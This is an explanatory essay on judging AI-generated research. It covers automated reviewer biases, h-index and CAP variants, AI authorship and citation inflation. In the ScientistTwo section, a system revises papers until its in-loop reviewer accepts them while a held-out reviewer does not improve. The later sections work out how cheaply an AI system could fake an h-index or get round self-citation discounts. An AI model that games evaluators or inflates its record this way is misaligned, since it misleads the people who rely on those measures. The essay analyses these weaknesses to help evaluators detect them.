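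That last figure, however, describes departments. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) explains that the REF does not release grades for individual articles, so researchers use each department's average. Errors on single articles partly cancel out in an average, which fits the argument of Lepori, Andersen and Donnay in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) that language models are more reliable for broad patterns than for judging individual papers. Comparing AI research systems by their average scores would be risky, because all of one system's papers may share a style that the automated reviewer scores too highly, and averaging would not remove that error.

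Scoring a paper from its abstract probably works because, in published research by people, a strong abstract usually accompanies strong research. Peer reviewers had checked most of these articles, and their authors had reputations to protect. An AI research system can write an equally strong abstract for an experiment that failed, and a score based on the abstract would be the same as if the experiment had succeeded.

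### Biases in automated scores

Automated scores respond to style. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes a study of over 99,000 REF articles. In many fields, complex language in the abstract was more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts' scores. Supplying the full text doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that full texts generally raise scores, although other research has not found that they improve accuracy. One explanation the paper offers is that models cannot follow complex methods and rate them highly because the description is long.

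Automated reviewers may also favour work that AI helped to produce. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, collected 70 one-page research proposals from student teams, some of which worked with AI. Human reviewers rated the two groups about equally, but GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals higher scores. The groups worked on the same research question in only one of twenty cases, so the topics might explain the difference instead. The study also found that a model can give scores close to human scores and still rank the proposals differently. An evaluator who has to choose between papers should therefore test a model's rankings as well as its scores.

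### ScientistTwo, a system built to pass review

ScientistTwo, a research system from Google and the University of Waterloo, uses an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer while producing its papers. In *ScientistTwo*, published in September, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave the system 107 problems from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. For each problem, ScientistTwo looks for a method that beats the one in the human paper, tests it and writes a manuscript. ScholarPeer then scores the draft. If the score is below 8 out of 10, ScientistTwo runs further experiments to answer the criticisms and revises the paper.

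ScientistTwo completed papers for 86 of 107 problems. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the papers, but this is weak evidence of their quality because ScientistTwo had revised them to satisfy ScholarPeer. Nam and colleagues therefore also used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had played no part in the revisions, and 72.1% of the papers met its acceptance standard. The success rate falls to 58% if the 21 problems without a paper are counted as failures.

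For 49 of the problems, the team measured acceptance at each stage of revision:

| Rounds of review and revision | ScholarPeer (used for revisions) | Stanford Agentic Reviewer (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The first round seems to have improved the papers in ways not specific to ScholarPeer, since the number that the held-out reviewer accepted rose from 24 to 36. After the second round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers and the held-out reviewer accepted two fewer. The drop of two could be due to chance, but a score that keeps rising while an independent score does not is the usual sign of Goodhart's law. The held-out reviewer's average rating barely moved, from 5.6 to 5.8 and then 5.7, so many of the papers must have been close to the acceptance threshold.

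The held-out automated reviewer, which ScientistTwo had not practised on, passed 72.1% of ScientistTwo's papers. It also passed 76.3% of a set of human papers from NeurIPS 2025 and 96.9% of a set that ICML 2026 had selected as spotlights. A conference would not necessarily accept 72.1% of ScientistTwo's papers, because the reviewer agrees with a human only about as well as another human does. It may also miss the same flaws as ScholarPeer, since both use language models. The score is weak evidence that ScientistTwo can choose important questions, because the problems came from papers that human reviewers had already found worth publishing.

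Other results in the paper are more informative. Nine experienced researchers rated 33 of the ScientistTwo papers equal overall to human-written ones, slightly weaker on method and stronger on the breadth of the experiments. In an audit of 49 papers, the code reproduced the reported scores every time. These results are good evidence that ScientistTwo can write competent papers that improve on existing methods. The automated score alone would be much weaker evidence, because automated reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers at high rates, as *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* notes.

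### The author-reviewer game

Authors who learn that reviewers rely on easily checked signals have a reason to produce them, and the extra papers give reviewers a reason to rely on those signals more. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, by Hongze Liu and colleagues, models this feedback as a game between a population of authors and a population of reviewers. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signals such as polish or an automated score. Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that use proxy assessment.

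An author's payoff is the benefit of acceptance times the chance of getting it, minus the cost of the work. The payoff advantage of acceptance-oriented over exploratory research is

D_A = α + βy,

where α is the advantage when every review is careful and β measures how much it grows as proxy assessment spreads. Reviewers save time with proxy assessment but give up accuracy, which they value to some degree. The advantage of proxy over careful assessment is

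D_R = γ + κx,

where γ is the advantage when every author does exploratory research and κ measures how much it grows as acceptance-oriented papers add to the load. Each population moves toward whatever currently pays more:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(α + βy)

dy/dt = ρy(1 − y)(γ + κx)

Here ρ is how fast reviewers adjust compared with authors. Setting each advantage to zero gives two thresholds. Authors prefer acceptance-oriented work once y exceeds y* = −α/β, and reviewers prefer proxy assessment once x exceeds x* = −γ/κ.

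With α = −1, β = 2.5, γ = −0.6 and κ = 1.2, the thresholds are x* = 0.5 and y* = 0.4. If a community starts below both thresholds, both shares shrink until all authors explore and all reviewers are careful. If it starts above both, both shares grow until everyone relies on proxies. Both end points are stable because a few people who change their behaviour do worse and change back. If the community starts above only one threshold, the result depends on its exact starting point and on which population adjusts faster.

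Suppose AI makes acceptance-oriented papers easier to produce and raises α to −0.5, so that y* falls to 0.2. Consider a community where 40% of authors do acceptance-oriented research and 30% of reviews use proxy assessment. Before the change, it was below both thresholds and moving toward careful review. Afterwards, D_A is −0.5 + 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, so authors start switching to acceptance-oriented work, although most reviews are still careful. If authors and reviewers adjust at the same speed (ρ = 1), the share of authors doing such work passes one half before the share of proxy reviews falls below 0.2, and the community ends up relying entirely on proxies. If reviewers adjust three times as fast as authors, the community returns to careful review.

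The remedies respond differently when papers become easier to produce. The organisers can pay for careful, decisive assessments of a share of submissions. In the model, this makes exploratory work the better choice for authors, whatever other reviewers do, if the share exceeds 1 + α/β. With the numbers above, the required share rises from 60% to 80% when α rises. The organisers can instead reward reviewers for careful work. The reward must exceed γ + κ = 0.6, a threshold that does not depend on α while α is negative. Once α is positive, authors do better with acceptance-oriented work even when every review is careful.

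The model is illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to data from a real conference. Easier production raises α only if it saves more resources on acceptance-oriented papers than on exploratory ones, and AI may well make exploration easier too. The model also doesn't show whether acceptance-oriented research is worse. In the paper's example, which uses different numbers, the careful and proxy outcomes produce the same number of accepted papers, but total scientific value is 40% lower under proxy assessment because an acceptance-oriented paper is assumed to be worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, total value would be higher under proxy assessment.

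### Mass submission and fixed acceptance rates

Many conferences accept a nearly constant share of submissions. From 2021 to 2025, NeurIPS accepted 25.5% on average, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, point out that a flood of weak papers then makes it easier for other papers to get in. If a venue accepts a share q of everything, receives N_h human papers and N_a generated ones, and rejects nearly all the generated ones, then the acceptance rate for human papers is

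q(1 + N_a/N_h).

If a venue accepts q = 25% of submissions and receives 10,000 human papers and 5,000 generated ones, it accepts 3,750 papers, almost all of them human. The human acceptance rate rises from 25% to nearly 37.5%, although the human papers are no better. Shan and colleagues worry that someone could deliberately flood a conference to help a few chosen papers, but careless mass submission would have the same effect. At three reviews per paper and three hours per review, the generated papers would also add 45,000 hours of reviewing, which gives reviewers another reason to use proxies.

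The formula assumes that reviewers recognise the generated papers as weak. If reviewers accepted them at the same 25%, the human acceptance rate would not change, but a third of the accepted papers would be generated. In both cases, acceptance becomes worse evidence of a paper's worth. A venue can avoid the rise in the human acceptance rate by keeping its standard constant and letting the overall acceptance rate fall, but it would still need people or tools that can apply the standard.

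### Uses that survive

Automated reviewers can still screen submissions if people make the decisions. Thelwall describes a biomedical funder that uses language models to flag grant proposals that look weak. Human reviewers then decide whether to reject them before full peer review. In the funder's tests, the models were better than chance at finding weak proposals but not reliable enough to use without human judgment. That judgment matters most for novel work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites Diogo Machado's study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people rated as more novel, while GPT-4o was not.

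Automated reviewers can also look for errors. A specific criticism is safer to use than a score because someone can check it, for instance by redoing a calculation that the model flagged as wrong. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, similarly says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* that AI is very good at spotting gaps but that judgment calls still need people. The criticisms need checking because many do not hold up in tests. When Carnegie Mellon University compared public review tools on a benchmark of 78 papers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's criticisms had a precision of 59.8%, so roughly two in five did not meet the benchmark's standard. Carnegie Mellon's own tool had the highest precision, at 95.5%.

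Scores remain useful if an evaluator calibrates them against human audits. An evaluator with 2,000 papers could have the model score all of them and have experts carefully review a random 100. If papers the model scores at 8 average 6 from the experts, the evaluator should treat other 8s as 6s. Thelwall similarly used linear regression to convert ChatGPT's scores for his 51 papers to his own scale, and the converted scores were 31% more accurate than guessing. The audit should include extra papers from the top of the model's ranking, because papers that exploit the model's weaknesses will collect there. The evaluator should also calibrate scores separately for each AI research system, and recalibrate whenever the system or the automated reviewer changes.

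## Counting citations to AI work with the h-index and its variants

Hiring and funding committees often treat citations as harder evidence than review scores, because each citation comes from an author who had some reason to mention the work. The h-index is the usual summary of an author's citations. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed it in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005) for people with careers of twenty or thirty years, and most of the difficulty in applying it to AI systems comes from that intended use.

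### Computing the h-index

A scientist has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and none of the others has more than h. If the papers are ranked from most to least cited, h is the last rank at which a paper has at least as many citations as its rank. For example, if ten papers have 40, 30, 20, 12, 9, 7, 3, 1, 0 and 0 citations, then h = 6, because the sixth paper has 7 citations and the seventh has only 3.

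Hirsch chose this measure because the simpler ones have faults. A count of papers doesn't measure their importance, total citations may come mostly from one paper, and citations per paper penalise anyone who publishes a lot. A high h-index requires many well-cited papers. Hirsch also found that a physicist's total citations are usually between 3 and 5 times h². The ten papers have 122 citations, which is 3.4 times their h² of 36.

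However, the h-index barely responds to one very highly cited paper. If the first of the ten papers had 40,000 citations, h would still be 6. An AI system whose only paper proved a famous theorem would never have an h-index above 1. Hirsch acknowledges this limitation for authors with "a few seminal papers" and warns that a low h-index is much weaker evidence than a high one.

The h-index varies by field as well. The ten most cited life scientists of 1983 to 2002 had h-indices from 120 to 191, while the highest Hirsch found in physics was 110. Hirsch attributes such differences mainly to how many references a typical paper in the field contains and how many papers each scientist writes, so the higher numbers don't mean that biologists are better scientists than physicists. The index also gives every coauthor full credit for a paper, however many coauthors there are.

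Finally, the h-index can only rise, which favours researchers with longer careers. Hirsch suggests dividing it by the number of years since the researcher's first paper to get a rate, m. He considers a physicist with an m of 1 successful, one with 2 outstanding and one with 3 truly unique. Edward Witten, who had the highest h-index in physics, had an m of 3.89.

Hirsch's simplest model of how the index grows shows what happens when papers become cheap. If an author writes p papers a year and each gains c citations a year, then after n years

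h = cn / (1 + c/p).

A scientist who writes four papers a year that each gain four citations a year has an h-index that rises by 2 a year, which is Hirsch's standard for an outstanding scientist. An AI system that writes 1,000 papers a year, each gaining only two citations a year, has an h-index that rises almost as fast. In this model, the yearly rise in the index can't exceed the number of citations each paper gains per year, however many papers are written. But the model assumes that every paper gains citations at the same rate. Real citations are very uneven, and a thousand papers will include some that happen to be cited much more than the rest, so volume probably helps more than the model implies.

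### Variants that correct for field, authors and volume

A field- and year-normalised count divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year:

normalised count = c / e,

where c is the paper's citations and e is that average. A mathematics paper with 12 citations where the average is 4 scores 3, and a biology paper with 30 where the average is 15 scores 2. Unfortunately, a flood of unread papers inflates these scores. In a field of 1,000 papers that average 10 citations, a paper with 20 scores 2. Add 1,000 AI papers that nobody cites, and the average halves and the same paper scores 4. An evaluator can avoid this by taking the average over a fixed set of journals or conferences.

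Other variants divide credit among coauthors. *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research valid across disciplines* proposes h_I, which is the h-index divided by the average number of authors on the h papers that count toward it. The reasoning is that fields differ in coauthorship habits, and more authors mean more self-citations, so the correction should make fields easier to compare. Another measure, h-frac, divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before computing the h-index.

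None of these charges an author for publishing too much. Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner of Intel designed the CAP index to do so. As Koltun and Hafner (2021) define it in *A Measure of Research Taste*, CAP is the number of papers for which

C − A − P ≥ 0,

where C is the paper's citations, A is its number of authors, and P is the number of papers the author published in the period. Each new paper therefore raises the bar for all the others. For a given year Y, the period is the five years ending in Y − 2, and citations count up to the end of Y. The two-year gap gives a new paper time to earn citations.

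Here is how the measures treat the ten papers, if each has two authors and all fall within CAP's five years:

| Measure | Ten papers | Same, but the top paper has 40,000 citations | Same as the first column, plus 30 uncited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 122 | 40,082 | 122 |
| Citations per paper | 12.2 | 4,008.2 | 3.05 |
| h-index | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| h_I | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| h-frac | 4 | 4 | 4 |
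| CAP | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With 40 papers, each one needs 42 citations to count toward CAP, and none has that many. Koltun and Hafner justify the penalty for publishing more papers by pointing to the work of reviewing and verifying each one. That argument was reasonable in 2021 and is much stronger for a system that can write a paper in two hours.

But CAP penalizes a careful negative result as much as a worthless paper. An author who withheld the four weakest of the ten papers would raise their CAP from 4 to 5. A developer therefore has a reason to hide a system's failures, which evaluators of AI research particularly need to see. Counting every registered run in P, published or not, would remove that incentive.

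Koltun and Hafner tested the measures on the 100 researchers with the highest CAP in each of four fields. The h-index correlated at 0.87 with the number of papers they had published, and CAP at only 0.24. The comparison somewhat favors CAP, because everyone in the sample had a high CAP and a narrow range weakens correlations. Still, 0.87 is so high that for these researchers the h-index is nearly a count of papers. CAP also needs to be corrected for field, since the top biologist in 2020 had a CAP of 63 and the top economist had one of 17.

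### Does the h-index still track recognition?

In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021), the same two researchers checked whether citation measures agree with scientific awards. They took the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. For each year, they ranked these people by citation measures and by awards such as Nobel Prizes and academy memberships, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This statistic is 1 when two rankings put every pair of people in the same order and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

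In physics, τ for the h-index stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 and then fell to 0.00 in 2019. Averaged over all four fields and two citation databases, the decline was smaller:

| | 1989 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| h-index and awards | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| h-frac and awards | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The h-index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead. Its average τ fell from 0.32 for rankings made in 2004 to 0.24 for those made in 2014, while h-frac's fell only from 0.36 to 0.33.

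Awards are a slow proxy for worth. Someone whose h-index rose in 2015 may not win a prize until 2035, which would weaken any recent correlation between the h-index and awards. But this delay should also have weakened the correlation for h-frac, and it did not. The difference between the two measures suggests that coauthorship contributed to the h-index's decline. Among highly cited physicists, the mean number of coauthors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019, as large collaborations listed every member on every paper. The decline remained after Koltun and Hafner removed everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors, so these collaborations alone do not explain it.

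So a widely used measure lost much of its value within a decade because scientists changed how they share credit, whether or not anyone meant to game it. AI could have a much larger effect. A model that received full credit for each of a hundred thousand papers it contributed to would soon have a higher h-index than any physicist.

### Who counts as the author

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. A citation to the proof could count for Alpöge, Anthropic, the model version, or the particular agent, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools and memory.

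Crediting the model version pools the work of everyone who used it. A model with a million users will have a higher h-index than an equally good one with a thousand, so the h-index partly measures sales. Crediting the agent is more precise, but an agent can change while keeping its name. For example, three academics created an AI author called Rachel So. *Project Rachel* (Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal, 2026) reports that a literature-synthesis system called ScholarQA generated Rachel So's first papers and an agent running Claude 4.5 took over later. Citations to Rachel So therefore credit two quite different systems.

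Crediting the laboratory makes size matter even more. Hirsch computed an h-index of 118 for the condensed-matter physics group in his department, where the highest individual value was 66. A larger group has more papers that might pass the threshold, and so does a laboratory with more computing power. The usual practice today is to credit the human user, with the advantage that a person is responsible for any errors. But the user's h-index then rises with access to a good model, and the evaluator learns nothing about the model.

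This choice greatly affects CAP. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 papers by one of its models, covering 372 open mathematical problems. If the model is the sole author, P is 722 and a paper needs 723 citations to count. Very few mathematics papers get that many. If each problem had a separate agent as its author, with an average of two papers per agent, three citations would be enough. A developer could avoid CAP's penalty for publishing many papers by giving each run a new name.

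Evaluators should record the user, laboratory, model version and agent configuration for every paper, then choose which of these to assess based on the decision they face. A university buying a research system wants to know about the agent and its model, while a funder wants to know about the people or the laboratory. Evaluators comparing systems should also draw the same number of papers at random from each, perhaps 100, because otherwise the more prolific system has an advantage unrelated to quality.

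### Whether citations from AI systems count

*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a publishing platform where AI agents would write, review and cite papers alongside people. Its Agent H-Index is an ordinary h-index computed from citations on the platform, except that self-citations count less. A citation counts 0.1 if it comes from the same agent or from an agent affiliated with the same human researcher, whom the platform identifies by ORCID, a standard researcher identifier. Every other citation counts 1, whether it comes from a person or an AI agent. A paper with 8 outside citations and 20 self-citations would have a weighted count of 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 10.

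Traxia is a specification with a partial prototype, and Dogah reports no empirical results, but some of the rule's behaviour follows from the arithmetic. Dogah says the weight of 0.1 makes self-citations nearly negligible. That is true for a human with fifty papers, but an agent can write many more. If an agent writes N papers, each citing all the earlier ones, its k-th paper collects N − k self-citations, worth 0.1(N − k), and the agent's index comes to about N/11. With no citations from anyone else, its index is 9 after 100 papers and 90 after 1,000. A system as fast as FARS could write 1,000 papers in 95 days. Dogah keeps a small weight because an agent may legitimately build on its own earlier work. A weight of zero would lose a little of that information but prevent agents from raising their index by citing themselves.

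The rule also gives full weight to citations between agents that run on the same model but belong to different researchers. These agents may well find the same papers convincing for the same reasons. Traxia already uses the version history of each agent's model to stop closely related agents from reviewing one another, and it could use the same history to discount citations between them.

*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) presents ASCollab, a network of AI agents that search large biological datasets for promising findings and cite one another's work. In every round, each agent produces a report, other agents review it, and the best reports enter a shared archive. A registry lists each agent's accepted papers and citations as its reputation. Agents search this registry for collaborators, so a well-cited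 agent may attract more attention and then more citations, even if its early lead was luck.

All citations in ASCollab come from agents in the same network, which have different assigned expertise and research styles but use the same underlying language model. These citations are evidence that a finding was useful to other agents. Liu and colleagues had human experts rate the quality of the findings, and still consider laboratory validation indispensable.

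Excluding AI citers altogether would be a mistake. If an AI system proves a theorem using a lemma from an earlier paper, the lemma was useful, and a count limited to human citers will miss more of this use as AI systems write more of the literature. But AI systems can also generate citations with almost no effort, which makes counts easier to inflate. Evaluators can keep two counts of independent citations, one from papers that people led and one from all papers. Where the second is much larger, they can read a sample of the citing papers to check whether any result depends on the cited work.

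### When publishers bar AI authors

Most academic publishers forbid naming an AI system as an author, though they generally permit AI assistance, according to Monperrus and colleagues. A citation database built from author lists will therefore credit people for work that AI mostly did, and will contain hardly any AI authors to compare.

Project Rachel tested what happens when an AI author publishes outside those rules. Its creators gave an AI identity, Rachel So, a Google Scholar profile and disclosed in every paper that the author was an "AI scientist". Journals and preprint servers would not accept such an author, so the team put the papers on an ordinary web server, where Google Scholar found and indexed them. The first paper appeared on 11 March 2025, and more than ten had followed by October. On 16 August, a journal invited Rachel So to review a paper, apparently without realising that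 the reviewer was an AI, and the team declined. The first known citation came on 26 August, in a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden.

Monperrus and colleagues think the student probably didn't realise either. One citation of this kind is very weak evidence about the papers' worth, but the episode shows that a publisher's ban doesn't keep AI authors out of citation databases. It also shows how much citation counts depend on the database used. Google Scholar, which collects documents from all over the web, contained 221 million citations for the 4,000 researchers in the awards study, compared with 102 million in Scopus, which is more selective.

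Evaluators can count citations to AI work without publishers changing their rules on authorship. Each paper could name its human authors as now and list the AI system, its version and its share of the work in a separate machine-readable field. Monperrus and colleagues suggest going further, with a dedicated "AI Author ID" and ORCID identifiers reserved for humans. Either approach relies on people disclosing their use of AI honestly. If disclosure hurts a paper's reception, people may present the best AI-written papers as their own, and the count for AI systems would then be too low.

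### Systems that last months

Citation measures take years to become available, but developers now replace models within months. The earliest possible CAP for an AI system that publishes its first papers in 2026 is the 2028 figure, which an evaluator can't compute until 2029. By then, few people will still be deciding whether to use that system.

Dividing the h-index by age makes matters worse at this scale, because the h-index rises only in whole numbers and so gives absurd rates for short records. A system with one citation after three months has an h-index of 1 and an age of 0.25 years, so its m is 4, just above Witten's.

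One response is to let each new version of an agent inherit the record of earlier versions. Under Traxia's rules, a retired agent's papers remain citable, and a later agent can formally declare that it inherits or rejects the earlier agent's commitments. This is good for the scholarly record, but inherited citations are poor evidence about the new version, which may be much more capable or have a new fault.

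A better option is to compare papers of the same age. An evaluator can divide each paper's citations in its first six months by the average for papers in the same field that appeared in the same month. Many good papers will have no citations by then (Rachel So's first took five and a half months), so the comparison works only when averaged over many papers. An evaluator could also forecast later citations, but that has its own problems.

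Citation counts build up slowly, but they remain useful even after the AI system that produced the papers is no longer in use. An evaluator who kept the review scores from 2026 can compare them with citations in 2029 to see which reviewers, human or automated, gave high scores to the papers that people went on to use. The evaluator can then give those reviewers more weight when judging the systems of 2029.

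### Attention fixed before the result

Citations to a result accrue only after it appears, so its producer can influence them. An evaluator could instead measure the attention a question received before anyone answered it, for example by ranking open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many of the top 100 a system resolves. AI results are now frequent enough for such a count to be informative. djbinder reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026.

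Such a ranking is much harder to inflate than a citation count, because mathematicians wrote most of the mentions over decades, without knowing which system would solve which problem. A system that writes a thousand papers and resolves no problems gets no credit, and a producer gains nothing by citing itself. The measure is also quick, since a system gets credit as soon as somebody has checked its proof. But a solved problem attracts a burst of new mentions, so the evaluator should stop counting mentions at a date before the results.

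ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by asking language models which of two is more important and combining the answers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) used this list in *On mass-produced math* to put OpenAI's October release in perspective, and found that the release included proofs for 90 of the 500 problems. Models can compare problems that hardly any paper mentions, and they can take account of consequences as well as fame. But some of the models that rank the problems come from companies whose systems solve them, and any shared preferences could favour those systems. The ranks are fixed within each edition, but the current edition has the same date as OpenAI's release, 6 October 2026, so a careful evaluator would check the ranks against an earlier edition.

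A count of solved problems is also hard to interpret without the number attempted. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems posed to it, in full or in part, or roughly 9%. A rival that solved 300 out of 600 would have a lower count but would probably be better at mathematics, if the problems were equally hard. Some of the solutions counted may not be new. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on a well-known list of Paul Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

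Such a list gives no credit for work that nobody had asked for, such as a new definition, a new theory, a question that opens up a field, or a method that makes a hundred small problems easy. Mentions also measure a problem's fame, and a problem can be famous because it is easy to state. The approach doesn't transfer easily to most other sciences, where few questions have an answer that everyone would recognise as final.

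Published lists of open problems have become targets too. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field", because anyone can paste a problem into a model and wait an hour or two. The solutions are real, but as effort shifts to listed problems, the number solved becomes a poorer guide to how much AI contributes to the rest of mathematics.

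The supply of good open problems is also limited. Tao (2026), a prominent mathematician, warns that they are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". He adds that anyone can generate more problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but that almost none would be worth the attention. New lists of problems will be easier to manipulate, because a developer can propose a problem that its system has already solved. Evaluators will have to ask experts whether a new problem was worth solving until other mathematicians have spent some years mentioning it.

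## How citation counts are inflated, and how to detect it

People have been inflating citation counts for decades. Researchers had shown that anyone could fake an impressive citation record well before language models could write a paper. AI makes such records easier to fake, and it also produces errors that look like fraud but often aren't.

### Inflation before AI

Much of the growth in citation counts involves no cheating. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, analysed more than 120 million papers and found that papers had become shorter while author lists, reference lists and self-citations had grown. Annual output rose from about 174,000 papers in 1950 to over 7 million in 2014. Fire and Guestrin interpret these trends as an example of Goodhart's law, but there could also be innocent explanations, since large experiments need large teams and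 search engines make it easier to find work to cite. Whatever the cause, a citation means less when every paper cites more work. They also found that 72% of papers had no citations five years after publication, so even one fake citation can lift a paper above most others.

People can also inflate citation counts by fabricating papers. In *One of the Great Stars in the Scientific Firmament* (2010), the computer scientist Cyril Labbé presented Ike Antkare ("I can't care"), a fictitious researcher. Labbé used SCIgen, a program that generates nonsense computer-science papers, to produce 102 papers that cited one another. According to the blog Backreaction (2011), this gave Antkare an h-index of 94 in tools that rely on Google Scholar, not far below the highest that Hirsch had found in physics.

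Two years later, a Spanish team did something similar without special software. In *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012) describe how they pasted together text from their research group's website, ran it through Google Translate and split it into six documents in less than half a day. They listed an invented researcher as the author, and each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group, making 774 false citations. The team put the documents on a university web page on 17 April 2012, and Google Scholar had counted the citations by 12 May.

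*The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013), the team's later account, gives the effect on its three authors. The most cited went from 862 citations to 1,297, but his h-index rose only from 15 to 17. The least cited went from 4 citations to 29, and his h-index rose from 1 to 4. The most cited author's h-index changed fairly little because the false citations were spread equally over all the papers, including many with far too few citations to count toward it. Someone who adds citations only to papers just below that threshold needs far fewer. One Spanish journal with an h-index of 12 had 16 articles with 10 to 12 citations each, so one to three more citations per article could have changed its ranking.

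The citations were still there twelve days after the documents were deleted. Google erased the invented author and the profiles of the three real authors only after the team announced what it had done.

### Buying citations

Some companies sell citations, which saves buyers the effort of faking papers themselves. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) first checked whether academics would have a reason to pay for them. They emailed over 30,000 academics at ten leading universities. Most of the 574 who replied said they consider citation counts when they evaluate candidates, and over 60% of those take the counts from Google Scholar. Fewer than 2% replied, so the exact shares may be off, but citation counts clearly matter to many people who hire.

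The team then invented an author at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 articles under that name. The articles cited only one another and other works by the same author. After the team uploaded them to three preprint servers, Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, and listed the author as the 36th most cited researcher on "Fake News", the topic of the articles. Some of the cited papers had never been written, and Google Scholar created entries for them from the references alone. One server deleted the articles two weeks later, but Google Scholar still counted their citations.

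Finally, the team contacted a company that offered an "H-index & Citations Booster" service at $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. The team bought 50, which appeared in five papers within 40 days. Four of the five papers were in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry, although the invented author wrote about fake news. Two of the papers cited none of their listed references in the main text.

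A more selective database would not necessarily keep bought citations out. The company listed 22 journals where it could place them, and Scopus indexes 14 of those. Discounting self-citations does not affect bought citations either, because they come from strangers.

### The cost of an h-index of 20

An AI system can raise its own h-index by writing a second batch of papers that cites its first. If each batch has m papers, and every paper in the second cites every paper in the first, then the first m papers have m citations each and the system's h-index is m. An h-index of 20 takes 40 papers, which a system as fast as FARS could write in four days. Hirsch would expect a successful physicist to have an h-index of 20 after 20 years.

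Traxia's Agent H-Index counts a self-citation as 0.1 of a citation. To reach an h-index of 20 by citing itself, a system would have to write 20 papers and then 200 more that each cite all 20. That is 5.5 times as many papers as it would need without the discount, and the ratio is the same for any target h-index. FARS would still need only three weeks to write all 220.

The price of a filler paper depends on what a database accepts as a paper. For *GHOSTCITE*, a study of fabricated references, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) paid about $800 for 22,800 requests to language models, or 3.5 cents each. Each request asked for 10 to 30 references. If a filler paper takes ten requests of similar length, it would cost about 35 cents, which is the lower end. At the upper end, a paper with real experiments might use the whole $3,000 model budget that each agent had in the shadow evaluations.

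| Cost per paper | 40 papers (no discount) | 220 papers (self-citations count 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.35 (filler text) | $14 | $77 |
| $3,000 (real experiments) | $120,000 | $660,000 |

Checking what enters a database protects against inflated citation counts much better than discounting self-citations does. If the database accepts filler papers, the discount adds only $63 to the cost of faking an h-index that many scientists take decades to reach. Accepting only papers with real experiments makes the attack expensive even without the discount.

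The attacker can also get around the discount by having one agent write the first 20 papers and another, registered to a different person, write the other 20. None of the citations then count as self-citations, so 40 papers are enough again. Or the attacker can write 20 papers and buy 400 citations for them, which would cost $2,000 at the company's bulk price of $5 each. That price dates from 2023 and may well have fallen, since language models can now write the citing papers.

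### References to papers that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references, combining real authors' names with a plausible title and journal. The largest count so far comes from an audit published in The Lancet in May 2026, in which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues used an automated system to check 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, among 97.1 million references that the system verified (Columbia Nursing, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, 2026).

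In the audit, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026. The number of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose less, from 3.5 to 36 per 10,000. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives this second rate as one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The two rates differ because some papers contain several fabricated references. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

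The problem seems more common in computer science, although the studies used different methods. Xu's team checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Software flagged 2,530 references, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand. They confirmed that 739 were invalid. Of these, 603 were untraceable and 136 cited real works but got details seriously wrong. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

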